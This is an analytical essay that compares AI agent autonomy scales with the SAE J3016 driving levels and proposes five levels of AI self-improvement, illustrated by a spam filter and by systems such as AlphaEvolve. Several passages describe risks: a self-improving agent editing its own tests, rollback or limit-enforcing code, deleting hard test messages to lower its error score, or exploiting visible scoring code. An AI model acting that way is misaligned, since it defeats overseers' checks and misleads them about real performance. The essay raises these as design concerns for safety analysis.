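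Confusion about when to take over already affects people who use agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) describes a study by Shome and colleagues in which some participants misunderstood when they needed to take control. These participants also became hesitant to give instructions because they didn't know how far the agent would go.

Goujon comes closest to replacing the fallback. He calls his transposition of J3016 "not mechanical" and offers a return to an earlier stable state as the counterpart of the minimal risk condition. Before an agent acts, the company must have a way to undo the act in less than five minutes, either a saved copy of the earlier state or a tested compensating action. Otherwise, the agent may not act and must refer the decision to people.

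Undoing a change isn't always safe, however. If an agent reconfigures an overloaded server and the change fails, undoing it brings back the overload. A stopped car has at least left the situation in which it could do the most harm. Referring an irreversible act to a person is a good fallback when waiting is harmless, and it then resembles the remote help that J3016 allows at Level 4. If the payment system is failing and the only remedy is irreversible, the company depends on somebody answering quickly, which is closer to Level 3.

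Goujon also separates his top two levels by the importance of the acts a system carries out without continuous supervision, rather than by the fallback. Level 3 covers acts of low or moderate importance, and Level 4 adds highly important ones. He gives each level an illustrative repair time, from two to four hours at Level 0 down to a target of under a minute at Level 4, whereas J3016 levels don't describe performance. The book is a preprint without measurements, and both the one-minute and the five-minute figures are design targets.

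### One request at five levels

Feng and colleagues define their five levels by the user's role, which can be operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. They illustrate every level with the same agent and the same request. The agent can use a computer through its graphical interface, browse the web, run code and write documents, and it shares the computer with its user. The user asks for help finding out how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022.

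At L1 the user is the operator and does the planning. The agent suggests queries when she opens a search engine, summarises a report if she asks, and offers to complete lines of code when she starts to analyse data. It acts only when she calls on it or approves its suggestion.

At L2 she is a collaborator. The agent drafts a plan, she edits it, and they divide the work. The agent reads and summarises reports while she forms hypotheses and analyses data. When it finds a paywalled article, it tells her, and she decides to skip it. If the agent starts citing references that don't exist, she can take over its part of the work.

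At L3 she is a consultant. The agent plans and does most of the work, and asks her which parts of the literature to explore and whether its references are reliable. She can pause it and request changes, such as holding off on the statistics until she has seen its research questions. She cannot edit its work freely and may have no way to take control.

At L4 she is an approver. Before the agent starts, she can specify which actions need her consent, such as whenever it reaches a login screen. The agent shows her its plan only to inform her, and it chooses the datasets itself. If a tool needs an access key, the agent asks her for one, and if she has none, it changes the analysis so that it doesn't need the key. Before writing the report, it asks her to confirm the format it has picked.

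At L5 the user is an observer. The agent finds the literature, downloads data, writes the code, draws the charts and revises the report several times. When something blocks it, it tries again or finds a way around the problem. The user can read its activity log, but can only affect the work by pressing an emergency off switch.

The user at L4 closely resembles the fallback-ready user of a Level 3 car, since she doesn't have to watch but must respond when the agent gets stuck. An L5 agent handles its own difficulties, as cars do at Levels 4 and 5. Feng and colleagues therefore still distinguish levels by who performs the fallback, even though their numbers don't match J3016's. Their lower levels have no close equivalent in J3016, because it has no level at which two parties draft a plan together.

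As J3016 levels rise, the person has fewer duties. Feng and colleagues' scale adds a loss of powers, and by L5 the user can only stop the agent. But an agent that never needed help and still let its user correct it at any moment would seem to give her an L5 user's duties and an L2 user's powers. Many people would want such an agent, and the scale has no obvious place for it.

### Autonomy as a design decision

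The example also illustrates Feng and colleagues' main argument, that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. The model, tools, computer and request are the same at all five levels, so capability can't explain the difference between them. The levels differ in where the developer has made the agent stop and ask. An agent can also have little capability but a lot of autonomy, such as one that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day.

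The example shows that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has, but they have more freedom to lower it than to raise it. A developer can always add an approval step to a capable agent. Removing approval steps from a weak agent nominally gives it more autonomy, but its report gets worse because nobody catches the invented references. Feng and colleagues accept that capability and environment influence autonomy. It seems that capability limits how much autonomy is sensible, and that developers decide how far below that limit to stay.

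*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) ties AI levels more closely to the driving levels. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can handle a wide range of intellectual tasks about as well as people can. According to Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's summary, the paper grades performance against skilled adults: a "competent" system matches the 50th percentile, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. The grades apply to both narrow and general systems. AlphaGo, for example, is a narrow virtuoso, and it would have the same grade if it only suggested moves to a human player.

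Morris and colleagues pair this measure of capability with levels of autonomy. Feng and colleagues read them as suggesting that powerful capabilities matter for the higher levels of autonomy, and reply that such capabilities make agents more effective at every level. The example supports this, since a researcher at L1 would also prefer an assistant that suggests good queries. But it doesn't show that any agent could safely move up to L5, where capability matters most.

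The method Feng and colleagues propose for measuring autonomy makes the separation harder to maintain. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reaches a chosen success rate, it is at L5. If not, the evaluator adds the kind of help a user gives at L4, then at L3 and so on, until the agent reaches the rate. Suppose the required rate is 80%, and an agent that its developer built for L4 succeeds on 60% of tasks with only L4 approvals and 85% with L3 advice. The test puts it at L3, although nobody has changed its design. If the evaluator raises the required rate to 90%, the agent may fall to L2.

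Feng and colleagues define an agent's level by how far it is designed to work without its user. J3016 likewise assigns levels by design intent, which keeps them from depending on capability. Feng and colleagues' test, however, measures the least help an agent needs to perform well enough, and that depends heavily on capability. A buyer might well prefer the test result, but it doesn't measure what the definition describes.

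### Conditions of use

J3016 combines role and domain in one scale. AI scales could have separated them, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel partly do, by grading each agent on three dimensions besides autonomy. Generality runs from one specialty to every kind of human cognitive task. Goal complexity runs from agents with no goal to agents that generate their own. Efficacy combines how much an agent can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter.

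| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Profiles like this cannot always be ranked, which is also a difficulty with the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, is at least as high as AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5 on every dimension, and the Waymo car is higher than AlphaGo on all four. The other three of the six possible pairs cannot be ranked. For instance, the car is more autonomous than Claude 3.5 Sonnet but less general.

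The efficacy grade hides a sum. Number the degrees of impact from 1 to 3 (constrained, intermediate, comprehensive), and the environments from 1 to 3 as well (simulated, reached only through people, physical). For any agent that can act at all, every entry in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's grid then equals

*efficacy* = *impact* + *environment* − 1.

Complete control of a simulation and slight influence over the physical world therefore both score 3. Adding the ranks assumes that a step in impact is worth as much as a step in environment, and nothing in the paper establishes that. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel describe the grades as heuristics, which seems right.

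Still, the extra dimensions let them set conditions on full autonomy (A.5) that a single number would obscure. They consider it undesirable unless developers have contained what the system can affect, aligned it robustly with human aims and limited its capabilities. Their advice therefore depends on where the system operates and what it can reach. A J3016 domain would capture some of that, but generality wouldn't, because it covers the kinds of task an agent can do, not the conditions in which it can do them safely.

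Hassan and colleagues make a similar substitution. Their Level 4 agent's domain is a field of expertise, which can be a technical area such as one family of web tools or a quality of software such as security. A car must detect when it reaches the edge of its domain and respond, by stopping if necessary, but the software scale doesn't specify what an agent specializing in reliability should do when the fault turns out to lie in a program outside its expertise.

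Zhu and colleagues depart further from J3016 by requiring a system to handle a broader range of tasks before it can move up a level. A true L3 agent has to cover the whole range of data work, from tuning databases to writing reports. They keep one system at L2 partly because all it does is turn questions into database queries. Under this rule, the driverless airport shuttle could not have reached Level 4, because it follows one fixed course. They conclude that no existing system fully reaches L3, and they group 11 research and commercial systems as "Proto-L3". SAE International rules out a similar in-between label, "partial" Level 4.

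Goujon's design has the best counterpart to J3016's domain. A company writes and signs policies for its agents, each valid in a particular area, and no agent may act where no policy applies. A policy engine decides whether to permit each proposed act, and a separate checkpoint verifies the permission before the act is carried out. Under J3016, a carmaker describes a feature's domain and builds the feature to respect it, while in Goujon's design a component outside the agent enforces the limit. That could be stronger if the agent cannot bypass the checkpoint, which Goujon treats as something companies still have to test.

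### Self-improvement on a general scale

General scales tend to put creative work near the top. Zhu and colleagues' L5 agent invents methods that advance its field, and could presumably use some of them to improve itself. But invention and independence don't always occur together. An agent that devised a better way to clean data while an engineer supervised every step would be doing L5 work with the level of supervision expected at L3.

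*ARYA* (Dobrin and Chmiel, 2026), a white paper by the chief executive and chief technology officer of ARYA Labs, describes a commercial AI system that improves itself, along with a framework of six autonomy levels, A1 to A6. An engine proposes a modification to the system, predicts its effect, checks its safety and applies it, at first to a limited part of the system. Another component learns which kinds of modification tend to succeed, so the system can also get better at improving itself. The engine cannot modify the system's "safety kernel", and the company says no part of the system can switch it off.

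These are a company's claims about its own product, and the white paper is inconsistent even about how many industries use the system, giving three in one place and seven in others. But the design is a useful test of what an outsider could learn from a general autonomy level. Someone who knew only that the system was at A5, for example, would not know whether a person had approved its last modification or whether it could alter its own safety checks.

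Making self-improvement the highest level of such a scale would wrongly imply that only very autonomous systems improve themselves, and that all of them do. Search programs have improved themselves for decades within limits that people set, and a robotaxi can drive all day without a human driver and without changing its own software. A scale avoids both mistakes if it divides the work of improvement between people and the system, as J3016 does with driving.

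### Logic or numbering

J3016's central rule is that a level changes when a particular duty passes from a person to the system, and the level determines which duties the person keeps. By that standard, Feng and colleagues keep most of the logic but use different numbers and leave out the domain. Goujon keeps the domain and a workable fallback, but separates his highest levels by how much is at stake. Zhu and colleagues follow J3016 through L3, then add jobs at higher levels. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel keep J3016's general direction and some of its level names, but an A.4 system may still need rescuing. Hassan and colleagues keep only the numbering, though their scale may still be a good measure of how large an assignment a tool can accept.

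The same level number means different things on different scales. A Level 3 car drives itself with a person on call. Depending on the AI scale, a level 3 agent needs its principal for critical decisions, consults its user about her preferences, works under constant supervision, plans code changes from a goal, or carries out minor repairs alone. Goujon cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which a group of AI agents reached level 3 of another five-level scale, where level 3 meant detecting faults early but not finding their cause or repairing them.

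## The five levels of self-improvement and the tests that separate them

A scale for self-improvement has to divide the improvement task, which consists of finding a weakness in an AI system, choosing a change, making it, testing it, and adopting or reversing it. No known standard defines the level names manual, assisted, programmatic, bounded and general, so the definitions below rely on the plain meaning of those names and on J3016's practice of identifying who performs each part of a job.

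The levels have names but no numbers because other scales already use numbers. Duan and colleagues, for example, have five numbered levels of recursive self-improvement, which *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (2026) describes as control over execution, strategy, experience, adaptation in deployment, and inherited ways of improving. The word "bounded" also has more than one meaning. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), it is the opposite of "open-ended" and seems to describe how far improvement can go, while in the name of the bounded level it refers to what people have put off limits.

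"Self" needs a definition too. As *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out, recursive improvement doesn't require one AI that rewrites its own code. Several AI agents, automatic tests and people can share the work. In *Who Improves the Robot?*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) offer a workable rule for what counts as part of a self-improving robot. An outside program, such as an agent that edits code, counts if the robot's improvement procedure calls on it and the robot keeps the program's changes. They also count only changes that outlast the task in which the robot made them, so a spam filter that tightens its settings during an attack and resets them afterwards has not improved itself.

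### One spam filter, five arrangements

Suppose a spam filter gives every message a score from 0 to 1 and moves anything above 0.90 to the junk folder.

In manual improvement, people do the whole improvement task. For example, an engineer reads users' complaints and notices that fake invoices are getting through. She writes a rule about attachments, tests it on 10,000 stored messages and installs it. When it blocks a real invoice the next morning, she removes the rule.

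In assisted improvement, AI does parts of the work while people direct it and approve each change. The engineer asks a language model to sort the complaints, draft the rule and run the test. The model may do nearly all the work, but the rule goes into use only if she accepts it.

In programmatic improvement, people write the procedure and fix the options and the measure of success, and the system runs the procedure. For example, a script tests four spam-filter thresholds on stored messages every night and installs the one with the lowest error score. Engineers have defined that score as the number of spam messages missed plus 20 times the number of real messages blocked.

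| Threshold | Spam missed | Real mail blocked | Cost with a weight of 20 | Cost with a weight of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 400 | 6 | 520 | 700 |
| 0.90 | 300 | 9 | 480 | 750 |
| 0.85 | 220 | 12 | 460 | 820 |
| 0.80 | 150 | 20 | 550 | 1,150 |

The script installs 0.85 overnight without anyone's approval. It would have installed 0.95 if the engineers had given blocked mail a weight of 50. People largely determined the result when they chose the options and the weight, and the script could not have written the rule about attachments.

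In bounded self-improvement, the system chooses, makes and tests its own changes within limits that people set. For example, an agent attached to the filter finds that fake invoices now arrive as pictures. It writes a detector that reads text inside images, collects examples to test it on, tries it on a small share of the mail and then installs it everywhere. The engineers let it change only the detection code and use up to 100 hours of computing a week. It may not install a version that blocks more than 15 real messages in their test set.

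In general self-improvement, the system can improve any part of itself, including its way of improving, without needing people. A spam filter at this level could rewrite the agent that writes its detectors, replace the test set, buy more computing power or change the measure of success. If it found that most spam comes from a few hundred hijacked computers, it might start building tools to track them down, because its goals would not be limited to filtering spam.

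| Step | Manual | Assisted | Programmatic | Bounded | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a weakness | People | People or AI | People, in advance, through the measure they fix | System, within limits | System |
| Choose a change | People | People, perhaps from AI suggestions | Procedure, from options people fixed | System, within limits | System |
| Make the change | People | People or AI | Procedure | System, within limits | System |
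| Test it | People | People or AI | Procedure, by people's measure | System, plus any checks people fixed | System |
| Adopt or reverse it | People | People | Procedure, by people's rule | System, within limits | System |

The top row of this table breaks J3016's pattern, in which jobs pass only from person to system. A language model at the assisted level may detect the fake invoices, while the nightly script can't detect anything its authors left out of the measure. Moving from assisted to programmatic therefore makes the system more independent but may make it much less inventive. Programmatic ranks higher only if adopting changes without approval matters more than thinking of them. Someone worried about control could reasonably take that view, but a research manager might well reverse the order.

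### Four questions that place a system

**Does AI do any of the work?** If it does none, the improvement is manual. Read strictly, this test leaves almost nothing at the manual level, because accepting even one line of code suggested by AI rules it out. The test also misclassifies some automatic improvement. A loop that adjusts a filter each night by trying four thresholds is hardly AI, but the improvement is clearly not manual. "AI" therefore has to include any automatic procedure that selects among changes.

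**Does a person approve each change?** If so, the improvement is assisted, however capable the AI is. Approval here means that a person can refuse the change before it takes effect. On Dobrin and Chmiel's company's scale, a system at A3 acts after a person approves, while a system at A4 acts and then notifies a person. Only A3 would count as assisted. Being able to undo a change later is useful, but it isn't approval, because the filter handles real mail in the meantime.

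An engineer who has to approve 200 changes in an eight-hour day has at most 2.4 minutes for each, so her approval can become a formality. The improvement is still assisted, because she keeps her role even if she neglects it, like the sleeping user of a Level 3 car. Batches are harder to classify. If the agent bundles 40 changes into a weekly release that she can only accept or reject whole, she approves the release but not the choices inside it. The most accurate description would then give two levels, assisted for the release and programmatic or bounded for the work that produced it.

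**Who wrote the search procedure and the measure of success?** If people wrote both and fixed the options to search, the improvement is programmatic. If engineers fix only the measure of success and let an agent improve the result in any way it can find, the improvement is bounded, and that measure is one of the limits.

A procedure can stay the same while producing new numbers every night. Zhou and colleagues make this point about robots that learn to recognise whether they have succeeded at a task. Their training software repeatedly refits the success detector, but the fitting method stays the same, so the refitting doesn't count as a change to how the robot improves. Similarly, a script that recalculates word weights from yesterday's mail is still programmatic.

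The number of options doesn't matter either. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, describes a brute-force search that considers every possible program up to some length and picks one that provably improves the system. People could write that procedure, so it is programmatic even though its options include every program up to that length. He notes that it is useless in practice. A string of 100 bits is roughly a dozen characters of code, but there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ such strings, and a computer that checked a billion a second would need about 40 trillion years.

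A language model inside a fixed loop is the hardest case to classify. People wrote the loop and the scoring, but the model proposes changes that nobody listed, by a process nobody wrote by hand. "Bounded" seems the better label, since choosing candidates is most of what a search does. But someone could argue for "programmatic" if they regard the model as one more component that engineers selected.

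**Are any parts, goals or resources off limits?** If people have put anything off limits, the improvement is bounded. Only limits that people impose count, because every system has physical ones. The test is still very strict. At Dobrin and Chmiel's top level, A6, "Open-Ended Self Improvement", the system can modify its architecture, algorithms and parameters. But each change needs a formal proof and permission from the protected safety kernel, so A6 is bounded. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on a language model for mathematics and search, separates its top two levels by goals alone. AI at L4 works within objectives that people define, and AI at L5 also identifies research objectives. An L5 system with a protected off switch would therefore be bounded too.

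This makes the bounded level very broad. It covers both an agent that may edit only the wording of its own instructions and a system that may redesign everything about itself except the off switch, so the label "bounded" is of little use without a list of the bounds.

General self-improvement requires ability as well as permission. A program that altered its own code at random would soon stop working, even if it had full access to everything. The other three boundaries, by contrast, depend only on who does what.

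"Without needing people" is also hard to apply to a spam filter. Spam is mail that people don't want, so the filter has to learn from people what they want. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) describes fully autonomous self-improvement as needing no externally labelled data and no help from other models. A spam filter probably can't meet that standard. It makes more sense to let people supply information as long as they perform none of the five steps, and to treat users who report spam as part of the filter's surroundings. Zhou and colleagues are stricter and put a robot at their lowest level, L0, if its lasting changes depend on people labelling data or intervening during improvement.

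### Counterparts in J3016

The improvement task replaces the dynamic driving task. Reversing a bad change, by taking the new version out of use and restoring the last one that worked, replaces the fallback. The permitted scope of change replaces the operational design domain, and it has to cover the parts a system may alter, the goals it may pursue and the resources it may use. The parts alone can make a long list, since *Levels of Self-Improvement in AI* counts around 30 sublevels at which an AI system might change itself, from hardware to its master algorithm.

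Manual improvement resembles Level 0 on the driving scale, and assisted improvement resembles Levels 1 and 2, where the driver supervises throughout. Bounded self-improvement resembles Level 4, because the system does the whole job in limited conditions, and general self-improvement resembles Level 5.

Programmatic improvement has no J3016 counterpart of its own. J3016 puts a fixed-course airport shuttle and a robotaxi at the same level because its levels don't depend on how much of the behaviour engineers specified beforehand. Under its rules, the nightly script and the agent that writes detectors would also share a level, provided each could reverse its own mistakes. The five-level scale separates them because the agent can do something its engineers never thought of. That difference in predictability is a good reason to separate them, but it isn't one of J3016's criteria.

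Level 3 of J3016 also has no counterpart, which is a more serious gap. None of the four questions covers who reverses a bad change. Suppose one agent restores the old filter by itself when complaints jump, and another alerts an engineer at home and carries on. Both are bounded, although the same difference separates Levels 3 and 4 in J3016. A description of a bounded system should therefore state who reverses a bad change, as well as the permitted scope.

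### Where the mapping fails

Restoring an old version of a filter may come too late, because a bad change can go unnoticed for weeks. Suppose the agent installs one change a night, makes a mistake on night 3, and an engineer finds it on night 30. By then, the agent has chosen 27 more changes by testing them on top of the faulty version. Undoing the mistake is more complicated than pulling a car over, because the engineer must either discard all 27 later changes along with it or remove only the mistake and run a combination that nobody has tested.

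Restoring the software also doesn't undo the effects it has already had. A user who missed a job offer in the junk folder has still missed it. The problem is worse for robots, as Zhou and colleagues emphasise, because resets are expensive, hardware can break and a trial can injure someone nearby. Planning for reversal therefore has to begin before adoption, with limits on which trials the robot may run.

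The mapping fails most seriously because the improvement task changes the system that performs it. A car that drives to the airport arrives with the same driving software and operational design domain. A self-improving agent might alter the test that decides which changes to keep, the program that restores old versions, or the code that enforces its limits. If the filter's agent could edit the stored messages, it could delete the hardest ones, and the cost might fall from 460 to 300 while users received as much spam as before.

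Zhou and colleagues deal with this by splitting the checking in two. The robot's improvement procedure includes a verification stage that accepts or rejects changes, and the robot may revise this stage. An independent evaluator outside the procedure judges any such revision, using tasks and a scoring rule that the robot cannot read, train on or modify. Zhou and colleagues reason that a verifier in charge of its own revisions could learn to satisfy its own standard without getting any better. The robot cannot change the safety rules either.

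That protection keeps a system at the bounded level by design. Even a robot at L5, the top of Zhou and colleagues' scale, would be bounded on the five-level scale. Without the protection, a system could move itself from bounded to general by removing a limit, which no car can do under J3016.

The word "unlimited" is also hard to apply to general self-improvement. Engineers can compare a Level 5 car with a typically skilled human driver, but nobody knows what improvements a typically skilled self-improving system could make.

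### Recursion is a separate property

Yampolskiy sorts self-improving software into three classes by what the changes achieve. Self-modification alters the code without improving it, as when a computer virus rewrites itself to avoid detection. Self-improvement, which he also calls weak self-improvement, makes the software better at its job but doesn't change its basic method. Recursive self-improvement, the strong kind, increases the software's ability to improve itself, and it could repeatedly replace the software's method with a completely different one.

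His best illustration of the weak kind is a program that speeds up other programs, applied to its own code. It might gain 20% the first time, 3% the second, and nothing after a few more rounds. The figures are illustrative, but diminishing gains like these are why a system that operates on itself need not be recursive in his sense. Buying more memory doesn't count as recursion either, though inventing a faster kind of memory would.

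A system's level doesn't determine whether its improvement is weak or recursive. If the spam filter's engineers let its agent rewrite the program that writes detectors, and the new program writes better ones, the system is recursive but still bounded. If they remove every limit and the agent finds nothing that makes it a better improver, the system has the permissions of the general level but achieves only weak improvement. Assisted improvement can also be recursive in a loose sense. When people and AI together build better AI, Yampolskiy calls it indirect recursive improvement, though he hesitates to call it self-improvement while the people themselves stay the same.

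Permission is closer to an idea Yampolskiy takes from Nivel and colleagues, who use the term "bounded autonomy" for a system that has elements it cannot modify. He asks, but does not answer, whether a recursively self-improving system must be able to change all of its code, or whether its goals and verification module could stay fixed from one generation to the next. If they can stay fixed, the most powerful self-improving system anyone builds might remain bounded. That would be welcome, because he suspects that a system removing its own biases might also remove constraints its programmers built in.

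Showing that a system is recursive takes an experiment. Suppose the filter's cost is 460. Evaluators give the old improvement program 100 hours of computing, and it brings the cost down to 440. They then restore the filter to 460 and give the new program the same 100 hours, and it brings the cost down to 425. The new program is the better improver, because everything else was equal. Zhou and colleagues define recursive gain through a matched comparison like this one, and they also require the gain to appear across different tasks. Their introduction instead describes it as each update yielding a larger gain than the one before. The matched comparison is the better definition, because gains will shrink as a filter nears perfection even if its improver keeps getting better.

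Duan and colleagues make a similar distinction at the top of their own scale. According to *A Relative-Computability Theory of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), they call a system "structural L5" if it keeps and reuses changes to its way of improving, and "effective L5" only if independent assessment shows that it produces better successors on a comparable budget. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) goes further: it grades only the evidence, from L0 to L3, and records human involvement separately. This seems the right approach for the five levels too, because a single level would blur the two facts in a report that a system is "bounded, with recursive gain shown".

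In 2015 Yampolskiy knew of no working software that improved itself recursively. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), which restates his classes, concludes that no deployed system has convincingly reached the recursive class. Zhou and colleagues find no demonstration of it among the robots they survey.

### A coefficient of self-improvement

The four questions concern roles and permissions, so two evaluators with the same facts could still disagree. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, tries to settle such matters with measurements. He gives a system scores from 0 to 1 on ten axes, including planning, memory, use of tools and self-revision, and combines them in a weighted geometric mean, *C*. He also adds up everything spent on the system, such as computing and operators' time, as a single resource cost, *R*. The self-improvement coefficient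 is

*κ* = d*C*/d*R*,

the capability gained per unit of resources. If *C* rises from 0.60 to 0.62 while the system uses 10 units, the average *κ* is 0.002 per unit.

Chojecki then sets numerical requirements for levels from AAI-0 to AAI-5. At AAI-2, "Self-Improving AI", *κ* must stay above zero for at least seven consecutive days in at least one domain. The system must also keep at least 80% of its baseline score for seven days while evaluators change the software around it and nobody repairs the system. At AAI-3, "Baby AGI", *κ* must reach a threshold published in advance in several domains, and the system must find and install a new kind of tool. AAI-4 is full artificial general intelligence, with results equal to those of human professionals, and AAI-5 is superintelligence.

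For the tool requirement, evaluators disable the new tool, and the system passes only if the gain disappears. This is an excellent check because it shows that the improvement came from something the system did, which a rising score alone cannot show.

The coefficient has no such tie. Chojecki interprets *κ* as growth driven by the agent itself, but *R* includes operators' time, so engineers who improved the system by hand would also produce a positive *κ*. He deals with authorship in the self-revision score, which weights each gain by how much of the proposing, implementing and validating was automatic. By default the three stages count equally, so a change gets a weight of two-thirds whether AI proposes and implements it and an engineer validates it, or an engineer proposes it and AI does the rest. The weight therefore doesn't show whether a person checked the change.

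The geometric mean creates another problem at the bottom of the scale, because a zero on any axis makes *C* zero. Systems at AAI-0 and AAI-1 have a self-revision score of zero by definition, so a simple office script and a very capable assistant that never revises itself would both have *C* = 0.

The coefficient and the gates can't replace the boundary between the bounded and general levels, because they don't test what a system is forbidden to change. A system barred from changing its own safety rules could pass every gate, while one with no limits could fail at AAI-2 because its changes keep making it worse. The gates could, however, provide the evidence of ability that the general level requires, which the question about limits doesn't provide.

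### Does an improving system escape?

Chojecki also offers a proof that, under certain assumptions, an AAI-3 system will reach AAI-4 and then AAI-5 using finite resources. The proof would turn I. J. Good's argument about an intelligence explosion into a theorem, so its assumptions deserve a close look.

He first converts *κ* to a normalised rate *k* that is always below 1. One of his two conversions is *k* = *κ*/(*κ* + *h*), where *h* is the value of *κ* at which *k* is one half. The central assumption, which he calls rate escape, is that

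d*k*/d*R* ≥ *a*(1 − *k*)^*β* for every *R* from the starting point *R*₀ onwards,

with *a* greater than 0 and *β* between 0 and 1. In words, each further unit of resources buys more capability than the last, without end.

But *C* can never exceed 1. Take a system with *C* = 0.60 and *κ* = 0.002. If *κ* never falls, *C* gains at least 0.002 with every unit and reaches 1 after at most 200 units, so the assumption must fail by then. In general, it fails within (1 − *C*₀)/*κ*₀ units, where *C*₀ and *κ*₀ are the starting values. No system can satisfy the assumption for every *R*, so the theorem as stated applies to no system.

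The inequality also conflicts with the normalised rate itself. Solving it shows that *k* would have to reach 1 within

(1 − *k*₀)^(1 − *β*) / [*a*(1 − *β*)]

units, where *k*₀ is its starting value. With *k*₀ = 0.19, *a* = 0.1 and *β* = 0.5, that is 18 units. Yet *k* is below 1 by construction, and it could approach 1 only if *κ* grew without limit.

A weaker version avoids both contradictions by assuming that rate escape holds only until *C* reaches some target, such as 0.95. The system in the example then reaches the target within 175 units. This argument is valid, but it shows only that a system that never slows down before its target will reach it.

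Several of the other assumptions work in the same way. Chojecki assumes that every axis score below its threshold, and every margin over human experts, keeps rising at some minimum rate. A planning score that starts at 0.7 and gains at least 0.01 per unit will then reach 0.9 within 20 units. The theorem gives people who doubt an intelligence explosion no reason to change their minds, because they doubt this assumption. They expect gains to dry up, as happens with Yampolskiy's self-optimising program.

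Even if all of Chojecki's assumptions hold, they don't guarantee that a system will pass one of the gates for AAI-5, an innovation score of at least 0.8. The score is based on how often the system adds useful tools and revisions, and Chojecki assumes only that this rate is positive. A system whose score stayed at 0.1 would satisfy that assumption but never pass the gate.

A better theorem might use a scale that Chojecki introduces elsewhere in the paper, −log(1 − *C*), which has no upper limit. Suppose a system halves its distance from a perfect score with every 10 units, so that *C* goes from 0.60 to 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Measured by *κ*, its progress halves at each step. On the logarithmic scale, its progress is steady, and it could accelerate without *C* ever reaching 1. An escape assumption on that scale would at least be consistent. Chojecki's experiments are synthetic, so they can't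 show whether any real system improves this way.

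## Placing real systems on the five levels

Engineers automated parts of AI design well before language models could write useful programs. These older systems are easier to place than recent ones because people specified nearly every detail of the search.

### Three earlier systems

A neural network's architecture is the number of layers it has, what each layer computes and how the layers connect. Engineers used to choose it by trial and error. In neural architecture search, they instead specify the permitted choices, and a search program builds a candidate network, trains it, measures its accuracy on data held back from training, and uses the score to pick the next candidate. If a network has ten layers and each can be one of five types, there are 5¹⁰ possible designs, or about 9.8 million. Nobody approves each design, but people chose the five types, the accuracy measure and the search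 program, so the improvement is programmatic. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) gives architecture search as an example of Yampolskiy's weak self-improvement, which leaves the basic method unchanged. It is also a doubtful case of *self*-improvement, because the search program designs other networks and doesn't change itself.

AlphaZero, a game-playing program from DeepMind, changes itself by playing against itself. Before each move, it searches ahead using a neural network that suggests moves and estimates who is winning. Training then adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to bring its suggestions closer to the moves the search ranked highest and its estimates closer to the actual results. A better network makes the next search stronger, which produces better games to learn from. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang,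 Hu and colleagues, 2025) credits this kind of self-play with superhuman performance in chess and Go. AlphaZero is still programmatic because the rules of the game determine who has won, and its designers wrote the search and training procedures, which stay the same even as its play improves.

The Self-Taught Optimizer lets the program that makes improvements work on itself. In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (2023), the researchers start from a seed improver, a short program that takes a piece of code and a measure of its quality, asks a language model for better versions and returns the best one. An improver is also a piece of code, so it can take itself as input:

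*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*)

Here *I*ₜ is the improver after *t* rounds, *L* is the language model, and *û* scores an improver by how well it improves solutions to other tasks. Suppose the seed improver raises the average score on a set of tasks from 0.40 to 0.50, and a rewritten improver raises it to 0.55. The rewritten one scores higher, so it carries out the next round. The researchers hypothesize that a program good at improving other code is also good at improving improvers.

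STOP is bounded because its language model proposes rewrites that nobody listed in advance. People still choose the tasks, the scoring and the model, whose weights do not change. The language model also sees the scoring function's source code, and nontrivial improvements became less frequent when the researchers replaced that code with an English description. Access to the exact scoring code helps a program optimize for the right goal, but it would also help the program exploit flaws in the scoring. For this reason, Zhou and colleagues would hide an independent evaluator's scoring rule from a self-improving robot.

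### AlphaEvolve and Google's own computing

AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, uses language models to rewrite programs. As Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*, the user supplies a program with its editable parts marked and an evaluation function that gives any version of the program one or more scores. The system then runs a loop. It picks an earlier version from its database and prompts a language model to edit it, including other high-scoring versions in the prompt. It then applies the edit, runs the evaluation function and stores the result. AlphaEvolve can also evolve some of the instructions it gives the language model, so it can change a small part of its own search method.

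Most of its results are not self-improvement. On more than 50 open problems in mathematics, for example, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. But Google also used it on the systems that train and run its own AI.

One of AlphaEvolve's targets was a kernel (a program tuned for a particular chip) that multiplies matrices while Google's Gemini models train. The kernel cuts each large multiplication into tiles, and its speed depends on their size. AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the tile size, judging candidates by their running time on Google's chips. Engineers collected the matrix shapes that the kernel's users needed, let AlphaEvolve work on half of them, and tested the rule on the rest. The kernel ran 23% faster on average with the new rule than with the one experts had written, which reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%.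 AlphaEvolve took days to do a job that had taken engineers several months.

AlphaEvolve also improved the rule that assigns computing jobs to machines in Google's data centres. It developed the new rule in a simulator, engineers tested it on recent data that had not been used to develop it, and Google then installed it in all the data centres. The rule recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity, which would otherwise sit idle. It only ranks machines that the scheduler has already found able to run a job, so a bad version could waste capacity but could not send a job to a machine unable to run it.

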